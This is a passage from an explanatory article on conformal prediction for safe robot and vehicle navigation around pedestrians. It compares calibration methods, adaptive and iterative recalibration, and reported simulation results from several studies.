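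A simple model shows the effect on the size of the regions. Suppose each person drifts away from the predicted path at a steady rate, independently of the others, with the same bell-curve errors as before: a standard deviation of 2 centimetres per step in each direction, or 40 centimetres after 20 steps. With enough data to measure the errors exactly, the radii would be as follows:

| What the designer calibrates | Encounters needed | Radius at step 1 | Radius at step 20 |
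|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate errors | 19,999 | 9 cm | 1.78 m |
| The largest error | 99 | 1.49 m | 1.49 m |
| The largest error after dividing each by its step number | 99 | 7 cm | 1.49 m |

Using the largest error makes the late regions smaller, because it avoids the conservative union bound, but it makes the early ones far too large. A robot would have to keep 1.49 metres away from somebody who can move only 15 centimetres before the next step. Dividing each error by its typical size first removes most of this excess.

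With the last method, the radius at step 20 is 1.21 metres for one person, 1.49 metres for ten and 1.56 metres for twenty. Each region grows slowly as people are added, but the robot has to avoid one region per person, so the total blocked area grows faster than the number of people.

Lindemann and colleagues combine the two approaches. They suggest using the largest error over all people, and they divide the failure probability among the time steps with a union bound. In a simulation with three pedestrians, they calibrated on 2,000 recordings and promised that all the regions over 20 steps would be correct in 95 percent of cases. All the regions were correct in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6 percent, which suggests that the union bound made them larger than necessary.

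In a second test, a simulated car at a crossing with four pedestrians kept the required distance in 99 of 100 runs. The test departed from the theory in several ways. For example, the theorem assumes that the planner always finds a path outside the regions, but the planner in the test could enter them at a penalty. The calibration applies only to scenes with the same number of people as the recordings, and Lindemann and colleagues leave varying numbers to future work.

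### People react to the robot

The promise depends on the next encounter being like the recorded ones, but the robot's movements can make it different. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't affect how people walk. They consider this approximately true of a cautious car, but not of a robot that comes too close to a pedestrian.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as circular. The size of the regions determines how the robot drives, which affects how people walk, which changes the prediction errors and so how large the regions should be. Recordings of pedestrians in front of a slow car are weak evidence of what they do when it accelerates.

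A simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it showed this. The predictor ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car. Its predicted regions were supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90 percent of cases, but after a single calibration, the actual share fell to nearly zero.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues) uses past errors to set the safety margin of a control barrier function. Its model of human behaviour was trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. In simulated crowds, the robot collided in 38.8 percent of runs with a filter that ignored uncertainty, 10.2 percent with a fixed margin and 3 percent with the adaptive filter. It reached its goal in 84.8 percent of runs with the adaptive filter, but in only 31.6 percent with the fixed margin.

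Gonzales and colleagues aimed for a safety level of about 99 percent, but their adaptive filter violated its safety constraint in 53.2 percent of runs. Their guarantee covers only one time step. If each of 80 steps independently had a 1 percent chance of failure, 55 percent of runs would include at least one failure.

### Adjusting the regions while driving

One response is to keep correcting the regions as the robot drives. In *adaptive conformal inference*, the robot enlarges its regions whenever a person turns out to be outside one and shrinks them slightly whenever the person is inside. With $\alpha$ as the permitted share of misses, $q$ as the radius and $\gamma$ as the step size, the update is

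$$q \leftarrow q + \gamma\,(\text{miss} - \alpha),$$

where "miss" is 1 if the person was outside and 0 otherwise. For $\alpha = 0.01$, one miss enlarges the radius by as much as 99 hits shrink it, so the long-run share of misses settles at about 1 percent. This works even if people react to the robot or change their behaviour.

This promise is weaker, however, because it limits how often the regions fail in the long run but not when they fail. The failures may be concentrated in the few seconds when a crowd behaves unusually. A robot could meet the 1 percent limit over an otherwise uneventful day even if its regions failed throughout the one dangerous encounter.

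*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of correction to limit how often the robot comes too close to anyone. It calibrates one score for all the pedestrians the robot is tracking, the square root of the sum of their squared prediction errors. No single error can exceed this score, so regions of that radius around the predicted positions cover everyone. But the score grows with the number of pedestrians. If ten predictions are each wrong by 20 centimetres, the score is 63 centimetres, although the largest error is still 20.

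The robot plans a path, checks it against the regions and, if it fails, tries a set of slower or braking manoeuvres. Sometimes none of them passes. The theorem accounts for this explicitly: the share of time steps with too little clearance is at most

$$\delta + r_T + (\text{share of steps with an untracked person or no approved manoeuvre}).$$

The term $r_T$ shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows, but only about as fast as $1/\log T$. In a dense crowd, the last term could be large, because each extra person can block a manoeuvre or escape the robot's tracking. Guo and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a four-legged robot and report a good balance between safety and speed.

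*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive regions to train a robot rather than to check its plans. A neural network receives the uncertainty of each prediction and learns to stay out of people's future paths. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 96.93 percent of runs with crowds like those in its training. It also coped better than earlier methods when people changed speed, followed different rules or walked in groups.

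*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circular regions with ellipses. Prediction errors are often larger in one direction than in others, and a circle has to be wide enough for the largest. The ellipses covered 60 percent less area, yet contained people 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often. Training also put extra weight on the worst 5 percent of runs. When a crowd of 20 people moved in unfamiliar ways in a 12 by 12 metre area, collision rates were 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than with competing methods.

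These networks learn to stay out of the regions because training penalises entering them, but nothing prevents them from entering. The figures therefore show how the robots performed in tests and are not upper limits on the chance of a collision.

### Recalibrating after each change

Another response is to keep recalibrating until the regions settle. Binny and Dixit run the robot with its current regions, record new encounters, recalibrate and repeat. They prove the process settles if the regions and the others' behaviour respond to each other weakly enough. The promised probability then applies to the final regions, but not to those used in earlier rounds.

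They tested this with simulated vehicles that avoid each other. With two vehicles, calibrating once made the regions too large. They missed the other vehicle in only 0.3 percent of predictions, when 15 percent was allowed, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, calibrating once made the regions far too small, and they missed in 40.4 percent of predictions against a target of 10 percent. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11 percent, or 7.1 percent if the predictor was also retrained each time. Without retraining, the regions had not settled, because they began to change again in later rounds. All three vehicles used such regions in the second test but only one did in the first, so the extra vehicle may not be the only reason for the difference.

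Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim to keep the promise in every round. Before the robot changes its plan, they enlarge the regions by the most that the change could affect other people:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert.$$

Here $q$ is the radius measured under the old plan $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\beta_T$ limits how far people's paths can shift for a given change in the robot's controls. The robot begins with very large regions and shrinks them step by step. With the simulated pedestrian, the regions maintained the promised 90 percent coverage throughout.

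In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius started at 8 metres. Based on the measured errors, 1.31 metres would have been enough, but the method let the radius shrink only to 3.82 metres in the first round. By the fifth round it was about 1 metre. The method calibrates a radius for each of the five quadcopters and uses the largest. This guarantees 90 percent for each one separately, but by the union bound only 50 percent for all five at once. In the test, the regions still contained the other quadcopters more than 90 percent of the time. There were no collisions with any method, so the test doesn't show that the extra margin was necessary.

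Promising a lower failure probability takes much more data. The test with the pedestrian used 1,000 runs per round to promise a failure probability of at most 10 percent. With the same formula and 95 percent confidence, a limit of 1 percent would take about 15,000 runs per round. A tighter statistical formula could reduce this to about 300, but that is still a lot of encounters with real people to collect after every change of plan.

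The value of $\beta_T$ is also hard to establish for people. The proof assumes that a small change in the robot's behaviour causes only a small change in theirs. A pedestrian at the edge of a road may not react this way, because a slight difference in a car's speed can decide whether they cross or wait.
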